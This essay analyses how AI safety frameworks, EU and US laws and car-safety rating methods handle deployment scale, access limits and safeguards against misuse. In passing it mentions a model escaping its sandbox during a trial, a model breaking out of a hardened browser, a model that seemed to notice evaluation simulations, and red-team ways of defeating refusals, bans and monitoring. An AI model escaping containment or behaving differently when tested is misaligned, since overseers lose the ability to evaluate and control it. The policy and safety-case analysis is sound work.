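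The self-improvement thresholds come closest to counting use. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that a model produces one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model could only do this if it were being used, so the Critical test measures ability and internal use together.

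OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra on September 1, 2026. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concerns only Astra's abilities. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, broke out of a hardened browser, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Anthropic's policy also began with capability levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version used the name "AI Safety Levels" for the safeguards required at each capability level, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8. It relies on regular risk reports and discusses the safety levels in an appendix.

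Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records updated thresholds for two abilities: automating AI research and developing new biological or chemical weapons. For the report's first threat model, misalignment in high-stakes settings, version 3.0 of the policy instead described systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. Reliance and access are both part of exposure, but a model used only inside one company could meet that description.

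Several of the "critical capability levels" in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) depend on whether a model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many attackers get that help, so the number of users is arguably implicit. But the framework gives no number, and a developer could estimate the harm from a fixed scenario without considering how many people will have the model.

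### Access limits as a safeguard

Once a model is classified as High, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Appendix C.1 of the Preparedness Framework lists three claims that can support this: users can't get the dangerous help, monitors will catch them before the harm becomes unacceptable, and the people given access won't use the model for severe harm. To support the third claim, called trust-based access, OpenAI lists staged expansion to wider groups, identity checks, measures to stop banned users from returning, and different rate limits for different users. These measures can make a High model acceptable to deploy without changing its classification.

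OpenAI rated Astra Critical for all users but varied their access. It planned to give advanced cyber use first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users. Two days after announcing the rating, it released the model to the public with stronger refusals.

The appendix is weakest on how to check that trust-based access works. For refusals, OpenAI suggests expert attacks, public bounties and benchmarks. For monitoring, it suggests measuring how quickly staff patch a new jailbreak and how many accounts testers can open without being noticed. For trust-based access, it suggests only expanding access in stages while monitoring carefully for abuse. That is also the first safeguard on the list, so a developer would be testing the safeguard by relying on it. Hiring people to apply with false documents and counting how many get in would be a more direct test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness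 Framework*, a forum commentary, criticizes the sections on safeguards more generally for not specifying how sure the company has to be.

Scale triggers one safeguard in OpenAI's framework. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs protection against its own misaligned behavior before "large-scale internal deployment". The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework similarly extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale". Ten thousand agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem would presumably qualify. The trial in which a long-running model got out of its sandbox might not have, because it involved only a limited number of employees.

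Section 3.2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists situations in which OpenAI must reassess a model. The examples include publishing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model, but not growth from one million users to a hundred million.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, gives scale a larger role. Its tiers in section 2.4 are still based on ability, but section 2.3 says that OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it judges the risk left after safeguards. Section 2.5 adds that the safeguards take account of how OpenAI releases and distributes the model. A wider release could therefore require stronger safeguards within the same tier, though OpenAI doesn't say how many users it would take.

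### Why developers leave users out

The most likely reason is that a single user may be enough to cause the worst harms. Suppose one person in 100 million would use a model to start an epidemic and could succeed with its help. A model with a billion users would almost certainly reach at least one such person, and the chance is still about 1% with a million users. If the epidemic would kill five million people, a 1% chance means 50,000 expected deaths. The model with a million users therefore needs very strict safeguards too, and a rule that lowered its tier because it has few users would be dangerous.

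Theft is another reason not to rely on planned deployment scale, since a plan to serve only 20 customers doesn't restrict someone who steals the model's weights. OpenAI requires strong security for every High model during development, before it has any users, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even if the company never plans to release it.

Even just before a release, the number of users is only a forecast, and the company has an incentive to forecast low if a low number means cheaper safeguards. Using a model's ability instead has a practical advantage, because ability doesn't change when a product becomes popular. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicle electronics, also leaves the number of vehicles out of its grades.

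For some risks, the number of customers may even be misleading. Anthropic argues in its August report that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. It has far fewer employees than customers, but its employees give models much more sensitive work.

### What capability tiers miss

Two equally capable models can differ a thousandfold in use. GPT-6 Cyber was available to only a few customers at first, while Astra, which was in the same tier and roughly as capable, was open to everyone.

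Suppose two models in the same tier have the same safeguards, which let through one dangerous answer in ten million requests. If the first model gets 100,000 requests a day, it gives one such answer every 100 days. If the second gets 100 million, it gives ten a day. A tier with the same requirements for both models therefore allows the second to do a thousand times as much harm. To do no more total harm than the first, the second would need safeguards that fail once in ten billion requests.

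Capability tiers also tend to leave out harms that build up from many small events. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the loss must come from a single incident. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice contributes each year to the death of one user in a million. With 500 million users, that is 500 deaths a year, ten times the threshold, but no single incident would reach it.

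OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in the newer document, but says that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. This is sensible, because the effect of propaganda depends heavily on how many people see it. But it also means that OpenAI has not set a number of users above which stricter rules would apply to this risk.

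A rule that wide use raises the requirements but narrow use does not lower them would meet most of the objections on both sides. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments in which its models operate, and that revision would be a good occasion to adopt such a rule.

### Reach in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model gets this status if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

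Annex XIII lists the criteria for that decision. Most concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to decide whether to classify the model as posing systemic risk.

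Ten thousand business users is a low threshold. It is about 0.03% of the EU's more than 30 million businesses, and any popular hosted model must be well past it. The count is also crude, because a freelance translator and a bank that offers the model to a million customers each count as one business user. The criterion fits open-weight models badly, since a company can download the weights without registering.

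In practice, the strongest models pass the computing threshold, so nobody needs to count their users. Reach matters for smaller models. If thousands of companies built the same cheap model into their customer service, the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk even though its training used far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Having few users doesn't automatically exempt a model above the threshold. Its developer can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but a small user base is weak support for that argument because it could become large within a month.

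Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Developers sign it voluntarily. Its safety and security chapter covers both roles of scale.

Appendix 1 of the Code lists the number of business users and end users as a source of risk, alongside the model's release strategy and the number and motives of people who might misuse it. It also says that a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's reach or if a small number of people can set it off, so it supports both the developers' argument and their critics'. The Code gives no number of users at which anything changes.

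Measure 5.1 lists staged access as a safeguard. Its examples are limiting API access to vetted users, gradually widening access based on monitoring, and not publishing the weights at first.

But under Measure 4.1 of the Code, developers are to define their tiers by capabilities. They may add other suitable measures, which could include the number of users, but they don't have to. OpenAI's cyber tiers follow this wording closely. According to their introduction, they "incorporate" risk estimates and other suitable metrics, but the three tier descriptions cover only what a model can do.

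### The 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, classifies services by their number of users, regardless of their abilities. Regulators can designate a service as very large if it averages at least 45 million users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The service must then assess each year the risks it poses to society, reduce them and pay for independent audits.

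Chatbots are hard to classify under this law. One that answers only from its training is not obviously a platform or a search engine, but one that searches the web looks much more like a search engine. OpenAI therefore reports user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature. It reported an average of about 41.3 million monthly EU users for the half-year to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the half-year to September. The feature went from just under the threshold to well over twice that level within six months, too fast for a yearly risk assessment to track. Late in 2025 the Commission said it was considering whether to designate ChatGPT.

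Grok came under the law because it was added to X, a social network that was already a designated platform. When Grok began undressing people in photographs there, the Commission could investigate whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding it, and it opened that investigation in January 2026. It didn't have to show that Grok was especially capable, and the harm came mostly from millions of ordinary images. GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, could stay below 45 million users indefinitely, so this law would not help with the risk that led OpenAI to restrict it.

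### California and New York

American state laws use neither users nor direct tests of ability as their trigger.

| Law | What brings a model or service under it | Do user numbers count? | Can the authorities limit deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Yes, as criteria for that decision | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large services | 45 million monthly users in the EU, then designation | Yes, they are the main test | Only as a last resort, through a temporary court-ordered block |
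| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same computing and revenue figures, after amendment | No | No |

California's law has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk by the single-incident test that OpenAI adopted, so small harms spread over many users don't count. However, large developers must review their safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, California lets the developer decide what counts as extensive.

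New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments dropped that ban and brought the text close to California's.

Revenue is a rough proxy for use, since a company that earns $500 million a year probably has many customers. But the figure covers the whole company, so a large retailer that trained a frontier model for ten of its own engineers would meet the threshold, while the developer of a free open model that millions of people run might not.

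The computing power used in training has the advantage that a developer knows it before anyone uses the model, but it doesn't measure how many people will. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that computing power becomes a weaker guide to a model's ability as training becomes more efficient. Under its proposal, a high figure could raise a model's tier, but a low one would not count as proof of safety.

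GovAI describes developers' own safety frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. That may help explain why the state laws require developers to plan for dangerous abilities but barely address how many people use a model.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

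The revised version of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

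All three would therefore let a regulator keep a model from the public, which neither state law does. A regulator could also use that power to limit a release. Officials got OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 Sol with about 20 customers when they had no licensing power, and a regulator that could block the release would be in a much stronger position to ask for the same.

Approval before release has a weakness as a control on scale, because the regulator has to decide before the model has any users. The regulator will naturally rely on tests of ability, as the June executive order does for cyberattacks. To control scale, it would need to review the model again after it had spread, or approve it only up to a certain number of users.

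The SAFE AI Act would count scale in another way, by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent's unintended actions did an average of $10,000 of damage to third parties per million tasks, its developer would owe $10,000 after a million tasks and $10 million after a billion. No one would have to choose a threshold. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a developer can't pay more than it owns.

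### Access tiers run by a public body

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose MAIAM, a three-tier system in which public bodies decide who may use which models. They argue that developers' frameworks and existing laws mostly cover what the developer should do as models become more capable, and leave open who else should have access to those capabilities.

| Tier | Meant for | Who gets access | Weights |
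|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI for Learning | Teaching and general AI literacy, with deliberately limited models | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2, AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Broad at the lower end; registered and identified users at the upper end | Open or restricted |
| 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable models and the work with the gravest consequences | Vetted organisations, for approved purposes | Not public |

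A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The system is placed in the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates, so a developer can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. Autonomy is rated from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start other agents. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if the other factors indicate a lower tier.

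"Usage" in this scheme means purpose, not volume. Mass communication with the public is one of the high-consequence fields, but otherwise Toh and Jain don't count users when they assign a tier. Like OpenAI, they treat access as a result of the rating, but in their scheme the tier determines the limits on access, whereas OpenAI can choose to limit access or rely on refusals instead.

Developers rate their own models today, which is quick, but nobody checks the result. Legislators can set thresholds with more authority, but they act slowly and their thresholds are coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, with an international organisation publishing common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet standards. Such a body would have to process many applications, and their proposal would be stronger with an estimate of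 the staff required.

The larger problem is that Tier 3 covers models with advanced reasoning, programming and agent abilities, which describes the chatbots that the public already uses. Read literally, the scheme would bar everyone outside a vetted organisation from using GPT-6 Astra, including people who only want help with a letter. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by giving the public a strong model with its dangerous uses blocked and reserving the unblocked version for vetted users. MAIAM would be easier to accept if it assigned tiers to particular abilities instead of whole models.

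## Rating a release by severity, exposure and controllability

A developer could rate a model release by severity, exposure and controllability, as car engineers rate hazards. This rating would be better than a capability tier in some respects and much worse in one.

### One model released four ways

Suppose a model can guide someone with little training through making a deadly weapon, and its developer is considering four ways to release it. Severity is S3, the highest class, for all four. Exposure is how often someone who wants to kill people gets to use the model, from less than once a year (E1) to almost daily (E4). Controllability is the share of those attempts that the operator can stop before anyone gets hurt: over 99% for C1, 90% to 99% for C2, and under 90% for C3. The ratings are hypothetical. The grades come from adding the class numbers, as they do for a car.

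| Release | Exposure | Controllability | Sum, with S3 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vetted customers | E1 | C1 | 5 | No ASIL |
| A tier for people who pass an identity check | E2 | C2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| Public hosted model | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Open weights | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

All four would get the same capability tier because the model is the same. Here the grade rises with the number of attackers who can reach the model, and again when the operator can no longer stop them. The scheme also lets a developer compare protections. Better monitoring could bring the public model from C2 to C1, and vetting could bring it from E4 to E3. Either change would lower the sum to 8, which is ASIL B.

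The top levels of the scales are too broad, though. A model that attackers use once a day and one they use a thousand times a day are both E4. C3 covers everything from stopping 89% of attempts to stopping none. If the operator of the public model stops 95% of attempts and nobody can stop any on the open one, open release lets through 20 times as many attempts, but the grade rises by only one step.

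### Where severity stops

The most serious fault is that the severity scale ignores how many people die. Under ISO (2018), engineers assess the harm to each person at risk, and the top class, S3, is death. A crash that kills one driver is therefore rated S3, and so is an epidemic that kills thousands. This matters little for cars, because few faults could kill more than a handful of people at once. But under this method, releasing the model to 20 customers requires no special safety measures, even if one misuse could kill 10,000 people.

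A longer severity scale would change the result. Suppose the severity class rose by one with every tenfold increase in deaths, so that one death was S3 and 10,000 deaths were S7. The release to 20 customers would then have a sum of 9 and get ASIL C. The other three would have sums of 11, 13 and 14, all beyond the top of the ASIL scale. ISO doesn't define severity this way, but the change would treat deaths the way the standard already treats exposure.

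Clause 6.4.3.11 can make the problem worse. It lets engineers argue that even a fatal and uncontrollable event needs no ASIL if several unlikely situations have to coincide. One of ISO's examples is a high-voltage fault after a crash that sets off the airbag and leaves the car partly in water with its wiring exposed. A developer might wrongly apply the same argument to a customer's employee, who would have to want to kill people and also get past the monitoring. These conditions are linked, because an employee who wants to kill people will try to get past the monitoring.

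Car engineers can also misjudge rare events. When they rate a sensor that detects children forgotten in hot cars, they should count how often drivers leave children in cars, not how often children die there. Suppose 30 children a year die this way in a country with 300 million vehicles. An engineer who divided deaths by vehicles would get one in ten million and might rate the situation incredible (E0). The sensor would then get no ASIL, although its only purpose is to save lives.

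### Rating the model without its safeguards

ISO 26262 restricts which safety measures can improve a part's grade, and its rules are a good test of whether a developer may count access limits when rating a release. Under clause 6.4.1.2, engineers rate a part as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. They count those mechanisms later, toward meeting the requirements that come with the grade. In the rating itself, they may count external measures that are available and sufficiently independent. ISO's example is electronic stability control, which can help a driver keep control when part of the chassis fails.

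A model's trained refusals are clearly internal, but an access tier is harder to classify. It works outside the model, so a prompt that defeats the refusals won't get anyone an account. But the same company runs both, and it may loosen both when it wants more customers. An identity check by another company would be more independent, though the developer would still decide whom to admit. On a strict reading, a developer's own access limits and monitoring are internal, so all four releases start at E4 and C3 and get ASIL D.

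The limits would still help meet the requirements, but they would have to be very reliable. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes a vehicle that follows roadworks along the hard shoulder of German motorways with nobody on board. The requirement to stay on the hard shoulder was originally rated ASIL D. The engineers then limited the steering angle, so that a faulty vehicle would drift into traffic slowly enough for other drivers to react. This lowered the requirement to ASIL B, but the steering limit itself had to meet ASIL D.

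By the same logic, a developer who accepts weaker refusals because only 20 customers have the model needs a stronger guarantee that nobody else can get it. The customer list, the login system and the security of the weights would have to be as reliable as the refusals they replace. Clause 6.4.4.4 also requires engineers to validate the assumptions behind a rating in the finished product, even if the hazard got no ASIL. Here, one of those assumptions would be that only 20 customers will use the model.

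### Splitting users into small groups

Access tiers make it easy to break clause 6.4.2.7, which forbids dividing situations so finely that the grade falls. Suppose a developer divides the users of the public model into ten equal groups and rates each one separately. Each group has a tenth of the exposure, so its exposure rating drops from E4 to E3 and the grade falls from C to B. With a hundred groups the grade falls to A, and with a thousand there is no ASIL, even though the same people are using the same model.

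ISO's remedy is to combine similar situations. A developer should rate two tiers separately if one gives users working exploits and the other only explains how to repair flaws, but together if both give the same dangerous help. When engineers combine similar safety goals, clause 6.4.4.2 requires them to use the highest of the goals' grades. Schranner and colleagues similarly analyse the most dangerous variant of a car and let it represent the rest. A developer could do the same with the least restricted version of a model.

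Staged rollouts raise a similar problem. If a developer has already scheduled the release to everyone, a low rating for the two weeks when 1% of the public has the model reflects little of the risk of the full release. The developer should rate the final stage and use the earlier ones to collect evidence.

### Counting customers

Clause 6.4.3.6 counts most against small rollouts, because it requires engineers to assume that every vehicle has the part. The equivalent for a model would be to assume that everyone will have it. A rollout to a random 1% of the public would then get the same exposure rating as a full release, because each user is as likely to be an attacker in both cases.

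Vetting could still lower the rating, because it changes who the users are as well as how many there are. In the earlier screening example, it cut the share of attackers about 18-fold, slightly more than one exposure class. If vetting counted as external, it would bring the public model from E4 to E3 and from ASIL C to B. The identity-checked tier was rated ASIL A in the illustration partly because it had fewer users, and the clause would not allow that as a reason for a lower rating.

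AI developers shouldn't copy this rule exactly. Most victims of a dangerous model would never have used it, and a release with a hundred times as many similar users reaches about a hundred times as many attackers, so developers have to take the total number of users into account somewhere. But the rule also prevents a manufacturer from excusing a dangerous part because few people have it. That purpose applies to AI too, and it is a good reason to grade even the release to 20 customers.

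### Controllability without a driver

The rules for controllability are harder to adapt. ISO defines controllability in terms of the people involved in the situation, "possibly with support from external measures", as quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. Koopman and Widen call controllability potentially problematic for vehicles with nobody on board. For the vehicle on the hard shoulder, Stolte and colleagues could only ask whether the surrounding drivers would get out of the way.

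Someone who gets bad tax advice from a model is roughly in a driver's position, because they can check the advice before acting on it. But a user who asks for a weapon doesn't want to prevent the harm, and the victims don't know about the request, so on a strict reading controllability would be C3 for all four releases. With the original exposure ratings, their grades would be A, B, D and D, and the scheme would no longer distinguish a hosted model from one with open weights.

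It seems better to count the operator's ability to stop misuse, provided the operator has measured it. An operator that needs two and a half hours to stop an agent, as OpenAI did in September, would have trouble claiming C1 for an attack that takes an hour.

Deliberate attacks also make the three ratings depend on one another. Attackers look for models with weak safeguards, so poor controllability can increase exposure. Faulty headlights, by contrast, don't cause a driver to encounter more dark roads. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 doesn't deal with security against malicious attacks.

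### A budget instead of a grade

Schranner and colleagues treat a conventional car's exposure as independent of its technical design. But a self-driving car's own decisions affect its exposure. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car whose designers decide that braking harder than 3 metres per second squared is uncomfortable. The car will then drive so that it rarely needs to brake at 4. Using that rarity to set the safety requirements, as if it were a fact about traffic, would risk a circular proof. Similarly, a developer who limits access to an AI system is choosing its exposure, so the developer can't use low exposure to show that the limit doesn't have to be reliable.

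Warg and colleagues propose a budget for each class of harm. The designers list every type of incident that could cause that harm, estimate how often each would do so, and make sure that the total stays below an agreed maximum:

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ < F

Suppose the budget for all uses of a model together is one event that kills more than 1,000 people in 10,000 years, or F = 0.0001 a year. The developer estimates 0.00002 a year from vetted users who turn malicious, 0.00003 from stolen accounts, and 0.00004 from members of the public who get past the model's refusals. The total, 0.00009, is within the budget. Doubling the number of vetted accounts would double the first two figures and bring the total to 0.00014, which is over the budget, so the developer would need better protection before expanding the tier.

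A budget has no maximum severity rating, and it counts every additional user. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose F and estimate very small frequencies from little data. Grades involve the same difficulty but hide it. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, note that ISO 26262 states neither the acceptable risk behind its grades nor how much each grade must reduce the risk. Car makers can manage without those numbers because they have long experience of which measures work, but AI developers have no such experience to show what an ASIL D release of a model should involve. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis.

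### An access limit in a safety case

A developer can include such estimates in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's lack of a dangerous ability from those based on safeguards that keep people from misusing it. Access limits belong in the second kind of case.

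*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. The case is meant to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't add expected harm above a chosen threshold. It makes three main claims: the assistant can do serious harm only by helping novices along one particular route, the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that risk below the threshold, and the safeguards will stay in place for as long as people use the assistant.

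Their risk formula resembles the earlier one for misuse, but the chance of success depends on how long people keep trying. A good safeguard can leave misuse possible, as long as getting around it takes so much time that most people give up.

Suppose ten novices a year try to make a weapon, and each needs 100 answers from an AI assistant. At five answers a day, this takes 20 days. If half of them would keep going that long and 10% of those would succeed, there would be 0.5 successes a year. If getting around the assistant's refusals adds 60 days, and only 4% of the novices would continue for all 80, the same 10% success rate gives 0.04 successes a year. If 0.01 a year would have succeeded without any AI, the assistant adds 0.03, which Clymer and colleagues call its uplift.

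They use identity checks mainly to make it hard for a banned user to return, but their model extends easily to an access limit. Suppose only a share *q* of the people who make an attempt can get the assistant, and the others carry on without it. Then

risk with the limit = *q* × (risk with AI) + (1 − *q*) × (risk without AI)

Subtracting the risk without AI leaves

uplift with the limit = *q* × (risk with AI − risk without AI)

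If vetting keeps out 90% of the novices, the uplift in the example falls from 0.03 to 0.003 successes a year. This assumes the remaining 10% are no more capable or patient than those kept out. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so a developer whose vetted users are professionals would need a separate estimate for them.

### Evidence that the limit holds

Clymer and colleagues have the developer hire a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Its members earn large sums if they succeed and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to go easy on it. During the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores instead of banning them, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Experts then adjust the result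 for methods the team can't legally use, presumably including stolen passports.

The developer could test an access limit in much the same way, by hiring people to apply under false pretences. If it turned away all of 300 independent applicants, the rule of three would put the admission rate for similar applicants below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A case for the release to 20 customers might look like this:

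| Claim | Evidence | When the claim lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff named by the 20 customers can use the model | Login records, failed break-ins by hired testers, audits of the security around the weights | Someone else gets in, or the weights leak |
| Very few of those staff would misuse it | Checks on their identity and work, and tests with false applicants | A customer adds staff without a check, or an approved user misuses the model |
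| The operator can stop misuse in time | Unannounced drills, timed from the first dangerous request to the shutdown | A drill or a real response takes too long |
| The remaining risk is below the threshold | An estimate of uplift that errs on the high side | The model gains new abilities or tools, or the developer admits more customers |

The developer should fill in the last column before the release and say what happens in each case. Koopman and Widen explain that a safety case normally covers a given environment and often relies on a person to keep the system within it, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A self-driving car has to enforce its own limits and also needs a safe response when something forces it outside them. A developer can close a stolen account but has no comparable response to stolen weights, so the evidence that the weights are secure has to be especially strong.

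### How fast the developer must react

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps testing the safeguards after release. If the estimated risk is on course to reach the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In one simulation, somebody finds a trick that makes the safeguards useless, and the risk crosses the threshold three months later. A one-month deadline is fast enough in that case, though Clymer and colleagues call the figure arbitrary.

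The delay exists because the novices Clymer and colleagues consider need weeks or months of help. A user who can do the damage in a few days would finish before the month was over. The ShinyHunters thefts, for example, took about 34 hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. A developer would have to limit access before the release to prevent them, because later restrictions would come too late.

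Admitting more people can also weaken the other safeguards. Clymer and colleagues point out that a larger public will find more workarounds, and people who mean no harm may publish them. In the example above, a published workaround might cut the 60 extra days to almost none. A developer that expands from 20 customers to a million therefore has to re-estimate both that delay and *q*.

Two of their assumptions look weaker for an access limit in 2026. They argue that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But the developer itself has a reason to remove an access limit, since every excluded customer is lost revenue. Requiring an outside body to approve each expansion would be better evidence that the limit will last. They also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, partly because models in 2025 didn't seem able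 to fake good behavior reliably. This is harder to assume of GPT-6 Astra, which often seemed to notice when it was in one of AISI's simulations.

### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine an access limit with refusals and monitoring. The chance that an attacker gets past all three is

P(passes vetting) × P(defeats refusals, having passed vetting) × P(escapes monitoring, having done both)

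Suppose vetting admits 5% of attackers, the refusals fail against 2% of all attackers, and monitoring misses 10%. Multiplying these rates suggests that 1 in 10,000 attackers gets past all three safeguards. But the attackers who pass vetting are probably more skilled than average. If 40% of them can defeat the refusals, and half of those escape monitoring, the true figure is 1 in 100. The combined estimate would then be a hundred times too low, even though all three measurements could be correct.

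Car engineers face the same problem. Schildbach explains that ISO 26262 lets them lower the grades of two redundant parts only if either part could do the job alone and the two are sufficiently independent. He also cites research that found separate teams writing the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Two filters from different suppliers may therefore miss the same cases, especially if both suppliers trained them on similar examples.

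An identity check and a trained refusal are more independent than two filters, because forging a document and writing a clever prompt take different skills. They can still share a weakness in the company that runs them. A thief with an administrator's account might be able to approve a new user and turn off that user's monitoring. In some access tiers, vetting replaces refusals, so the developer can't count both as safeguards. For example, OpenAI gives users in its Daybreak Red tier a model that almost never refuses.

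Testing the layers separately can hide these connections. Suppose half of attackers need 10 days to defeat the refusals and another 10 to replace their banned accounts, while the other half need 100 days for each. If a developer has a separate team measure how long it takes to replace accounts, and adds the average of 55 days to every attacker's time for defeating the refusals, it will conclude that the fastest attackers need 65 days, when they need only 20. The developer would get a more accurate estimate by having the same testers apply for access, attack the model and try to escape the monitoring, and recording each tester's total time.
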